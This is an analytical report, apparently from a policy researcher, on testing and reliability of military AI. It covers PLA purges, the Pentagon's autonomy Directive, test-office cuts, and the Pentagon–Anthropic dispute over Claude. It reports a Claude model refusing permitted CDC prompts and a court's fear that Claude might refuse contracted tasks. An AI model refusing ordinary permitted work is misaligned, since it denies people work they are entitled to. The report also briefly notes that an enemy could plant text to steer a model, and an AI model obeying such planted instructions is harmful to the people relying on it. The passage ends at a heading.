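Xi has removed many of the experienced officers whom PLA Daily calls irreplaceable. In January 2026, China announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, who were, according to Lim, the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Only one of the six generals named in 2022 to the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, remained. Fravel notes in *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military* that the remaining general's career had centred on discipline and personnel.

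Lim argues that the purges could make the AI meant to compensate for weak commanders less reliable. An officer who has watched his superiors disappear has a reason to report that his unit is ready when it is not. Decision-support software then uses many such reports to propose a plan that relies on unprepared units. The commander may trust the software's precise figures more than he would have trusted the officer.

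Suppose a hypothetical force has 50 Swarm trucks and reports 45 ready, but only 30 would work. With 48 drones to a truck, the software would plan an attack with 2,160 drones, but only 1,440 would take off. More computing power would not fix this, and even comparing units might not reveal the problem if they all exaggerated by about the same amount.

China's leaders know that such reports exist. Disciplinary rules issued at the end of 2025 warned officers against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". Lim found 77 articles from 2025 in PLA Daily, the army's official newspaper, that linked AI to the quality or management of its data, up from nine in 2018. None of the articles he searched connected bad data for military AI with officers' fear of the purges. The writers may not have seen the connection, or they may have known that the newspaper could not print it.

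Lim himself says the argument applies less to autonomous weapons than to decision-support systems. Recognition software is trained mostly on data from cameras, radar and sonar, which officers' fear does not distort. But people write the reports on weapons trials, and a unit that can invent training results can presumably also invent a swarm's hit rate. A faulty weapon could then pass its tests even if its training data were sound. Lim does not make this second argument, and no public case confirms it.

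The purges could also make testing more honest by removing officials who took bribes to approve bad equipment. The officials who replace them may be more honest but less experienced, and may be afraid to tell Xi that a favoured project has failed. An article in China Leadership Monitor finds that officers' biographies mostly support the view that Xi is cleaning up corrupt parts of the PLA to prepare it for combat by 2027, although the scale of the purges has probably set that effort back.

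### Testing standards and missing accident reports

In 2020, Kania found no public PLA policy describing how it tested autonomous weapons and no known Chinese equivalent of the Directive. The PLA had several bases for weapons trials, though, and she thought the PLA was fairly pragmatic about safety and reliability. Those findings are six years old, and the PLA may have written new rules since without publishing them.

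More recent Chinese statements show interest in testing but give few details. Xi called for rigorous trials and CETC called for realistic drills, but neither call included a required success rate or a minimum number of attempts. On 1 July 2026, researchers from the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences joined a seminar at Tsinghua University on managing the risks of military AI, according to CISS (2026), a research centre there. Their participation suggests some concern within the PLA about these risks, but it does not show what tests a drone must pass before troops receive it.

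The public record of accidents is just as thin. Kania mentions that some Chinese armed drones had crashed, but a crash is little evidence of how well software chooses targets. There is no Chinese counterpart to the detailed accounts of the Patriot shootdowns or the boat collision off California. Those American accidents became known through auditors, published inquiries and people who talked to reporters, so the lack of similar Chinese accounts doesn't show that Chinese systems are safer.

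Suppose the United States and China each have five accidents with autonomous systems, and each accident has a 60 percent chance of becoming public in the United States but only a 5 percent chance in China. The probability that none becomes public is then about 1 percent for the United States and 77 percent for China. The 60 and 5 percent figures are made up, but as long as Chinese accidents are much less likely to become public, a lack of reported accidents in China is weak evidence of safety. It is not evidence of hidden accidents either, because there would also be no reports if nothing had gone wrong.

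This secrecy may affect American decisions even if the PLA tests its weapons carefully. Officials in Washington who see only successful launches on television may overestimate China's drone swarms and rush their own drones into service.

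## The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons and the cuts to testing

The Directive is the main written safeguard against the United States rushing an autonomous weapon into service. It is an internal policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress. President Trump ordered a rewrite in June 2026. A year earlier, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut most of the staff of the office that independently checks whether new weapons work.

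### What the Directive requires

The Pentagon issued the first version of its rule on autonomous weapons in November 2012, as FAS reported at the time. The January 2023 revision expanded the text from 15 pages to 24 and added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to advise weapons programmes, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Michael Horowitz, whose office wrote the revision, told Breaking Defense and other reporters that it was "not a major policy change".

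The Department of Defense's current directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define the appropriate level. Officials can therefore require more human judgment for a drone hunting vehicles in a town than for a gun shooting down missiles at sea, but outsiders have no standard to check a weapon against.

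The limits on time and area are clearer. A weapon must complete its attack within the period and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must break off or get new instructions from an operator. Operators also need clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off. But a drone that has lost its radio link can't receive an order to stop, so the limits set before launch are then the main protection.

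The Pentagon's Directive requires realistic testing however the military buys the weapon, and the tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected. The Directive puts the Pentagon's research chief in charge of work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but sets no numerical thresholds itself.

The Directive does not cover mines, cyber weapons or unarmed vehicles. If the boats that collided off California in 2025 were unarmed, it did not apply to them.

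### Reviews, exemptions and waivers

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the research chief in the first review and the acquisition chief in the second.

In the first review, the officials check the weapon's design and test plans. In the second, they check that testers have assessed its reliability under realistic conditions, that someone will watch for changes in how and where troops use it, and that lawyers have approved it. A weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially from those the officials approved, so someone has to judge whether each software update is substantial.

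Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from these reviews, though not from testing. The same exemption covers supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or deployed drones against objects such as missiles, and autonomous weapons that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. A supervised gun that selects and fires at people approaching a base would still need both reviews.

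In War on the Rocks, Horowitz defends the exemption for defensive weapons, arguing that armed forces have used them for decades and that existing checks are enough. The Phalanx gun supports his argument. But the Patriot would presumably qualify for the same exemption, and the Army's ordinary checks did not prevent the shootdowns of 2003.

The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The weapon must still be tested, but senior officials no longer have to confirm that the tests happened.

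The Directive does not forbid any kind of autonomous weapon, including one that selects human targets. The Pentagon does not disclose which weapons it has reviewed. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson refused to discuss particular systems. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* describes the department as still disclosing little in 2026. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the reviews have ever stopped a bad weapon or delayed a good one.

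### Whether misreadings slow useful weapons

Horowitz argues that people in the Pentagon hold back useful weapons because they misread the Directive. Some think it bans autonomous weapons. Others think it requires a human "in the loop" for each attack, or that it regulates research and prototypes as well as weapons about to be fielded. A programme manager who believes any of this may drop a promising design or make it depend on a radio link that China could jam.

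He is right about what the text requires, and the Pentagon official quoted by NOTUS was still making the second mistake in 2026. Because the Pentagon keeps the reviews secret, it is harder to establish how much delay the rule causes.

The reviews may also discourage people who understand the rule. Horowitz calls them a simple checklist that any weapon should be able to pass, but CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* described the process under the 2012 version as "incredibly rigorous". A manager who expects a rigorous review has a reason to avoid it by having an operator select every target.

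That choice makes a drone less useful under jamming. But if its recognition software does as badly in snow or against camouflage as the software in the Dutch tests, the semi-autonomous version may be the better weapon. Horowitz himself thinks it is easier to show that software can target ships and aircraft accurately than to show that it can judge whether a person is a combatant.

### How much a clean test record proves

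Suppose a weapon goes through *n* trials without a failure. If it really fails at a rate *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 300 clean trials, testers can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent. The same formula gives the earlier figure of about 3,000 clean trials for a rate below 1 in 1,000.

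Testers who see one failure need about 473 trials, instead of 300, to show a failure rate below 1 percent. A good weapon can also fail a test by chance. One that fails only once in 10,000 attacks, ten times better than the 1-in-1,000 standard, still has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials.

A Switchblade 600 costs about $100,000, so firing 3,000 would cost about $300 million. Testers can save most of that by flying the same camera and software on a reusable drone, or by replaying recorded video, but neither method tests the fuse or the final dive.

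They also have to decide what counts as a trial. A drone that passes 1,000 civilian cars for every tank it attacks has 1,000 chances to make the worse mistake of attacking a car. Even if it does so only once for every 10,000 cars it passes, it will attack about one car for every ten tanks.

The calculation holds only if the trials resemble real use. Testers could have run the Air Force's missile-recognition system thousands of times on its first sensor without learning how badly it would perform on the second.

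The software must also stay the same across trials. If a company updates a drone's software every week and testers can manage 100 trials a week, even a perfect record shows only that each version's failure rate is below 3 percent. Results from earlier versions still count if an update changes only the battery display, but they count for much less if engineers have retrained the recognition software, because it is hard to predict which pictures the new version will get wrong.

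The Directive requires retests after such changes, and testers are supposed to use automated tools for them where feasible. Even so, the Pentagon needs more testing if it wants its drones to change faster.

### The cuts to the operational test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over the M16 rifle, which had malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which had failed tests. The armed services have their own test teams, but the office approves their test plans for major weapons, judges the results and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. This gives Congress a second opinion on tests by a service that may badly want the weapon. Under the Directive, the office also oversees standards for testing autonomous weapons and for collecting data on them after fielding.

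Hegseth ordered the cuts on 27 May 2025 in the Department of Defense memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that got in the way of deploying weapons quickly. He limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, ended its contractor support within a week and expected to save more than $300 million a year. The memo does not mention China or any other rival.

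Published figures for the office's size before the cuts differ. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives 82 civilians and 12 military staff. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled. The office had recovered to 45 civilian positions by January 2026, so the lasting cut is between 45 and 64 percent, depending on the starting figure.

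GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit published on 30 June, breaks down most of these positions by area:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |

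The air, naval and land teams, which would presumably handle most armed drones, went from 48 positions to 19. The space and cyber teams recovered much more of their staff, going from 24 positions to 18. The office also lost a directorate whose work included emerging technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

### What the auditors found a year later

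The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, having previously ranged between 237 and 266. Some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. Civilian staffing fell proportionally more, so the number of programmes per civilian position rose from about 2.1 before the cuts to 3.8 after the partial recovery.

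Staff told GAO that they had to take on more programmes, including some in fields they did not know well. One such field was electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that autonomous drones are supposed to withstand. Ending a support contract also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months.

In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes in a fast-track route for buying weapons called the middle tier of acquisition, even though Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to cover more of them. Staff worried that the services could use the route to avoid tests required by law. If any of the other 95 or so programmes are for autonomous weapons, the Directive still requires the developers to test them realistically, but the service that wants the weapon will largely oversee those tests itself.

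GAO credits the reorganisation with streamlining some processes. It also found a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, though it found no confirmed case. The lack of confirmed cases is only slightly reassuring, because weapons in development in 2025 may not reach troops for years, and an office with fewer people will probably find fewer faults.

The public can also now see less of the evidence. By 31 July 2026, the office's unclassified annual reports were no longer on its website, according to a letter from members of the armed services committees published by Senator Warren's office (2026). The Pentagon had also missed a deadline to explain to Congress how the cuts had affected testing.

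A smaller office that promotes responsible AI has had similar trouble. It had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026, KJZZ reports. In GAO's survey of ten AI projects, four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets, which come from a memo and are not binding rules.

In a November 2025 speech, Hegseth defended faster buying by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This makes sense if the likely failure is that a disposable drone doesn't work. But a fault that nobody finds before combat is also an operational risk, and the cuts to testing made such faults harder to find.

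### The order for a new Directive

Trump's deadline for a new Directive passed on 3 September 2026, 90 days after he signed the memorandum, NSPM-11. Three months later, the Pentagon had not published a revised text.

The Pentagon may have revised the Directive without publishing it. In April, the Joint Staff approved its revised targeting doctrine without telling the public. According to Bloomberg News, the doctrine includes the prediction that the speed of war and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This puts the race argument in an official document, but it does not order the military to adopt such systems.

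The memorandum also describes competitors as fielding autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight, and it orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". But it also requires rigorous testing, standard test methods and, if money is available, a plan for an AI test range. The new Directive could therefore be looser or stricter than the old one and still comply with the memorandum.

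The Directive must also be reviewed every year, its first fixed review schedule, according to CSIS. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that innovation can make an AI policy outdated within six months. That is a good reason for frequent reviews, but each one is also a chance to weaken the rule.

In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Horowitz writes that updating the Directive makes sense, but that the update's value depends on what it contains. Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, points out in the same piece that a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it. The cuts to the test office matter because a stricter Directive would achieve little without people to check the tests.

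Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and former Marine, sent Hegseth a letter with six questions on 12 June and asked for answers within two weeks (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). He asked how the new text would prevent attacks on friendly forces and on civilians in countries that host American troops. He also asked whether the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff working on civilian harm, and whether allies knew about autonomous weapons in their territory.

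Gallego's most original concern was that an enemy might deliberately cause an accident. If Russia or China could trick a hastily fielded American drone into killing civilians in an allied country, that country might close its bases to American forces. The enemy could then gain more from making the drone fail than from shooting it down. About a week after sending the letter, Gallego told NOTUS that he had not heard back.

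### The counter-drone memo

While the Directive was under revision, Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026 that sped up approvals for systems that detect or stop drones, including jammers and guns. Some of these systems can work as supervised autonomous weapons. The Pentagon was responding to a surge of unauthorised drones over American bases. "The Department will take down barriers so our warfighters can take down drones," Hegseth wrote (quoted in Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*).

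The Directive exempts supervised weapons that defend bases against drones from its senior reviews. Ordinary safety and legal reviews are therefore among the main checks on these weapons before they enter service, and the memo shortens those reviews. According to ExecutiveGov, the memo does not change the rules on when troops may use such weapons.

Commanders must now weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. This is sound in principle and matches including *d*, the loss from waiting, in the earlier worked example. But an official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, and a request that gets no answer within 30 days goes to Hegseth's office. Neither ExecutiveGov nor Vincent describes a similar duty for officials who approve a request, so an unsure official may find it easier to approve one.

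The memo's other changes are harmless only if they remove duplicate paperwork rather than evidence. A check is a duplicate if the Pentagon would know just as much about the weapon without it.

| Change | Removes only paperwork if | Loses evidence if |
|---|---|---|
| Officials use another service's approvals and test results | The system, the threat and the surroundings are the same | The new site has different weather or more civilian aircraft |
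| No repeat safety review unless a material change creates new risk | The change really has no effect on safety | Nobody tests whether a software update matters |
| Legal reviews take no more than ten days after lawyers receive the information they need | That information includes the relevant test results | Lawyers have to decide before the trials are finished |
| Interim approval when tests suggest low or manageable risk | Only the write-up is unfinished | Important trials are unfinished |

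Sharing results can even produce better evidence. If the Army and the Navy each run 150 trials of the same jammer without a failure, each can show that the failure rate is below 2 percent, and by combining their results they can show that it is below 1 percent. But if the Navy relies on the Army's results and skips its own trials, the Pentagon saves time but can only show that the rate is below 2 percent.

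Hegseth issued a corrected version dated 5 November. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the new version removed references to a particular deputy general counsel, dropped a sentence about coordinating a "fielding review" with that deputy, and sent completed legal reviews through the task force's own legal adviser. The changes may have only replaced one lawyer with another, or they may have removed a check. The Pentagon did not immediately explain them. The corrected version still has officials record a delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction".

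GAO had already proposed ways to speed up testing without losing evidence. In December 2025 it recommended involving testers earlier, when a design is still easy to change, and testing repeatedly during development. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. By August 2026 it had not carried out any of them, according to the letter from members of the armed services committees.

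### The 2027 defence bill

Congress could write parts of the Directive into law, so that the Pentagon could no longer drop them by itself. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would do this for the senior reviews and add criteria for testing. It would also require ways to supervise a weapon and end an attack, and records of how the weapon selected its targets (Xiaodon Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The draft still supports autonomous weapons, urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

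The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could provide evidence that no test range can. If American drones made 3,000 attacks in a year, they would give testers enough trials, all under real conditions, to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. The data would be useful only if crews reported their failures honestly, and testers would still need to separate results from different software versions.

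The test office would have to make sure that autonomous weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt. Yet the Pentagon's 2027 request would cut the office's budget by two thirds. The 2026 defence law requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job, but Congress and the Pentagon evidently disagree about how much that is.

The House committee's version is shorter. It requires the Pentagon to update the Directive, taking many of the same issues into account, but is less specific about what the update should contain.

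Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that, as of mid-November, Congress still had to negotiate a final bill and the bill's prospects were uncertain. If the provisions fail this year, they may return. Greenberg Traurig reports that Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill on which the Senate text is largely based, is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee when Democrats take control in January.

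## The dispute over using Anthropic's Claude in autonomous weapons

Companies that sell AI to the Pentagon can also limit its use through conditions in their contracts. The American company Anthropic did this with Claude, its large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to answer questions and carry out tasks. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop two of its conditions. Anthropic refused, partly because it considered Claude too unreliable to run an autonomous weapon.

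### From a contract clause to a blacklisting

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

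That autumn the two sides began negotiating over a new Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, and on 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

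Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Amodei replied publicly that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential.

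On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months for the Pentagon to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March. That morning the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

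### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled on 27 August that most of them were unlawful. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, though the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

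A federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the designation under the second law. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks that the contract allowed, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In the majority's view, the company's motives did not matter. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

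The majority's fear has some basis because training affects which requests a model refuses, although Anthropic's usage policy is only a contractual promise by the customer and the company cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude or alter a model after delivery. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix this. A commander would consider a similar refusal in combat a failure. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it and could look for refusals, but testers may not think of every situation in which one would matter.

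On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed similar rulings before (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The Pentagon planned to move all its classified work off Claude by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The rest of the government can still buy from Anthropic. On 1 December, *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (unwire.hk, 2026) reported that approved public-sector cybersecurity teams could use the company's Claude Mythos 5.2 model.

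### What Anthropic said Claude could not do

Anthropic's reliability objection to autonomous weapons was about present technology. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said he had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted. He supported the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine. He called mass surveillance of Americans incompatible with democratic values, an objection that better software would not remove.

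Besides questioning their reliability, he wrote that autonomous weapons need oversight and guardrails that do not yet exist. In an essay that January, he had argued for "bright red lines" on AI in surveillance and weapons to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". A better model might resolve his concern about reliability but make his concern about totalitarianism more pressing, because a reliable drone army could be very useful to a tyrant.

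Amodei's statement gives no error rate and no threshold at which he would change his mind. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) adds that Claude, like all AI models, can produce wrong results and behave unpredictably, and that an error could contribute to the death of American troops or civilians. This is a good reason for caution, but it applies to some degree to any weapon. The claim fits the results of *Humanity's First Exam*, in which the best models became noticeably less accurate when they had to answer consistently. But that test used everyday puzzles, and a weapon might need to perform much better, or might only have to do a narrower job.

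The Congressional Research Service wrote in April that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude, or any similar model, in an autonomous weapon. Anthropic was therefore refusing a future use, and there were no test results from such a weapon available to settle the dispute.

### The Pentagon's answer

Pentagon officials argued mostly about who should decide and said little about whether Claude was reliable enough. Hegseth told Anthropic that no supplier would hold a veto over the Pentagon. Michael said that a company could not sell AI to the department and then not "let it do Department of War things", according to Fortune (2026). The appeals court considered balancing the risks of new technology to be the defence secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

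Michael also saw Anthropic's limits as a practical obstacle to giving drone swarms and underwater vehicles more autonomy to compete with rivals such as China, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. His main example was Golden Dome, a planned missile shield partly based in space. He told Pirate Wires that there might be only 90 seconds to stop a missile, too little time for a person to find it and shoot it down. He also said AI could help distinguish warheads from decoys.

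This is the race for speed that Scharre describes. It is also one of the easier cases for autonomy, because the targets are missiles and a person may not be able to respond in time. Michael said Anthropic was open to this. But he also said that at a meeting in December 2025, its leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for exceptions to their limits, which would be absurd with only 90 seconds to act. Anthropic denies ever asking for an approval role.

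The phrase "all lawful uses" sets no standard of reliability. Congress has not legislated on how reliable the Pentagon's AI models must be, and the Directive's testing rules are a policy that the Pentagon can change. A contract with that phrase therefore lets the Pentagon decide how reliable a model must be. The Directive puts Michael, as research chief, in charge of work on minimum thresholds. He told reporters that the military was developing procedures to allow more or less autonomy depending on the risk. That approach seems sensible, since a missile in space and a person in a town call for very different thresholds, but it does not replace evidence that a particular model meets those thresholds.

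### Why a language model is harder to certify than a missile seeker

A missile seeker does one job with a few kinds of input. Testers know roughly which conditions matter, such as range, angle, weather and decoys, and can test a sample of them. They may still miss something, as happened with the Air Force's missile recogniser.

A language model commanding drones might receive any combination of orders, intelligence reports, radio transcripts and pictures. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible messages just 100 fragments long. Nobody has a short list of the message features that could change the model's answer, which is a bigger problem than the number of messages, since the number of possible camera images is also astronomical. A misspelt place name might change the answer, or a sentence that an enemy planted in a document for the model to read.

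A language model can also give different answers to the same question, because it calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text and usually picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. Engineers can make it always pick the most likely fragment. This makes mistakes easier to reproduce but does not prevent them, and rewording the question may still change the answer.

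Small error rates add up when a model works through a long task by itself. Suppose it gets each judgement right 99 times in 100, and an attack requires 50 judgements. If the errors are independent, it will get all 50 right in about 60 percent of attacks (0.99⁵⁰). Some of the errors in the other 40 percent would be harmless, and the model might catch others, but testing single answers would not show how many.

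According to the California court's order, Anthropic cannot patch Claude like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace the old one. A delivered model therefore stays the same, and test results remain valid for as long as the Pentagon keeps it. But its replacement may behave differently even on tasks that nobody meant to change, so testers have to recheck those too. Retrained seeker software has the same problem, but testers have far fewer tasks to recheck.

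The Pentagon and cloud companies test each new Claude model with prompts that imitate real work, and compare its answers with earlier baselines and human responses. This is reasonable for software that summarises reports for an analyst. For a model that orders attacks, testers would need thousands of clean trials, as with any other weapon, and would first have to agree on what counts as a realistic trial.

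### Claude in the Iran war

The United States was still using Claude when it attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), a Washington Post report republished by The News International, describes the model's role in the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before Maven.

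According to The Decoder, the Post reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It is unclear how much of this was Claude's work and how much came from Maven's other software, so the figure of 1,000 targets is not necessarily the number Claude identified. The system also reportedly recommended weapons and used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike.

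All of this was decision support, and the US military says humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. A thousand strikes in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Many teams work at once, so that interval is not the time anyone spent on each target, but such a pace makes automation bias more likely.

On the first day of the war on Iran, a strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly students. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a New York Times report that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. The school's building had once belonged to a military complex, according to Al-Monitor (2026), which is consistent with NOTUS's report of outdated data.

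The reported findings do not identify Claude or Maven as the cause of the error. If old data caused it, a human planner using the same data might have made the same mistake, though a slower process might have left time to check a recent image. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven performed. The campaign shows that the military could use a language model on a large scale in wartime, but not how often the model's advice was wrong, let alone how often a weapon would err if it acted on that advice without human involvement.

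### Other companies and NSPM-11

Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. OpenAI, which announced a Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, now publishes similar limits. In July 2026 it said its contracts did not allow its technology to be used to direct autonomous weapons or conduct mass domestic surveillance, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It added that companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone".

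In an internal memo in February, Amodei reportedly dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". How much OpenAI's limits differ from Anthropic's depends on the contract's exact wording and who gets to interpret it. Some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity.

NSPM-11, Trump's June 2026 memorandum, adopted the Pentagon's position in a clause on ending contracts with companies that restrict how the government uses their AI. Ending a contract is much milder than a supply-chain designation, because the company can still sell to everyone else, including military contractors. But the threat limits what a supplier can do about a known weakness in its model. It can warn the Pentagon or decline to sell, but if it offers the model for intelligence analysis and rules out its use in weapons, it risks losing the whole contract. OpenAI published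 its limits a month after the memorandum, so the government may tolerate some restrictions that it has agreed to.

### Who should set the limits

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues that officials accountable to the president and the public must make decisions about war. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, it adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter important technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. Voters cannot remove Amodei as they can a president. A company also lacks the secret intelligence needed to judge how much harm a delay would do. A commander using models from three companies might have to follow three sets of limits.

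One reason to listen to a model's makers is that they know how they trained it and where it failed in their own tests. Anthropic's warning also put a large contract at risk, which makes it more credible than marketing, although the company benefits from a reputation for caution. Seventeen former national security officials warned the appeals court in October that the designation could discourage companies from setting safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. If suppliers lose business by admitting that a product is not ready, those that stay silent will have an advantage, much like a state that fields weapons early while its rival is still testing.

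A government can keep the final decision on using a model in weapons and still require makers to disclose their models' known failures, and have its own testers check those disclosures. This would be better than relying on a company to refuse, since the Pentagon can buy another model. But it would need enough independent testers, and cuts to the operational test office have left the Pentagon with fewer.

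## How opposing autonomous systems could escalate a crisis

Two autonomous weapons can each pass all their makers' tests and still start a fight when they meet, because neither maker knows how the other's weapon will react. When two American drone boats collided off California in 2025, the Navy could examine the software of both, but the United States and China can't examine the software of each other's boats.

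Suppose armed patrol boat A answers any threatening move with one 1.3 times as strong, and armed patrol boat B answers with one 0.95 times as strong. A's engineers guess that rival boats respond at 0.7, so in their simulations each exchange multiplies the threat by 1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91, and the encounter dies down. B's engineers test their boat against a copy of itself, which gives 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90, so that encounter also dies down. When A meets B, each exchange multiplies the threat by 1.3 × 0.95 = 1.235, and after ten exchanges it is about eight times as strong as at the start.

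Both boats did what their designers wanted. A's engineers made a reasonable but wrong guess about the rival, and more tests of A alone would not have corrected it.

### The flash crash of 2010

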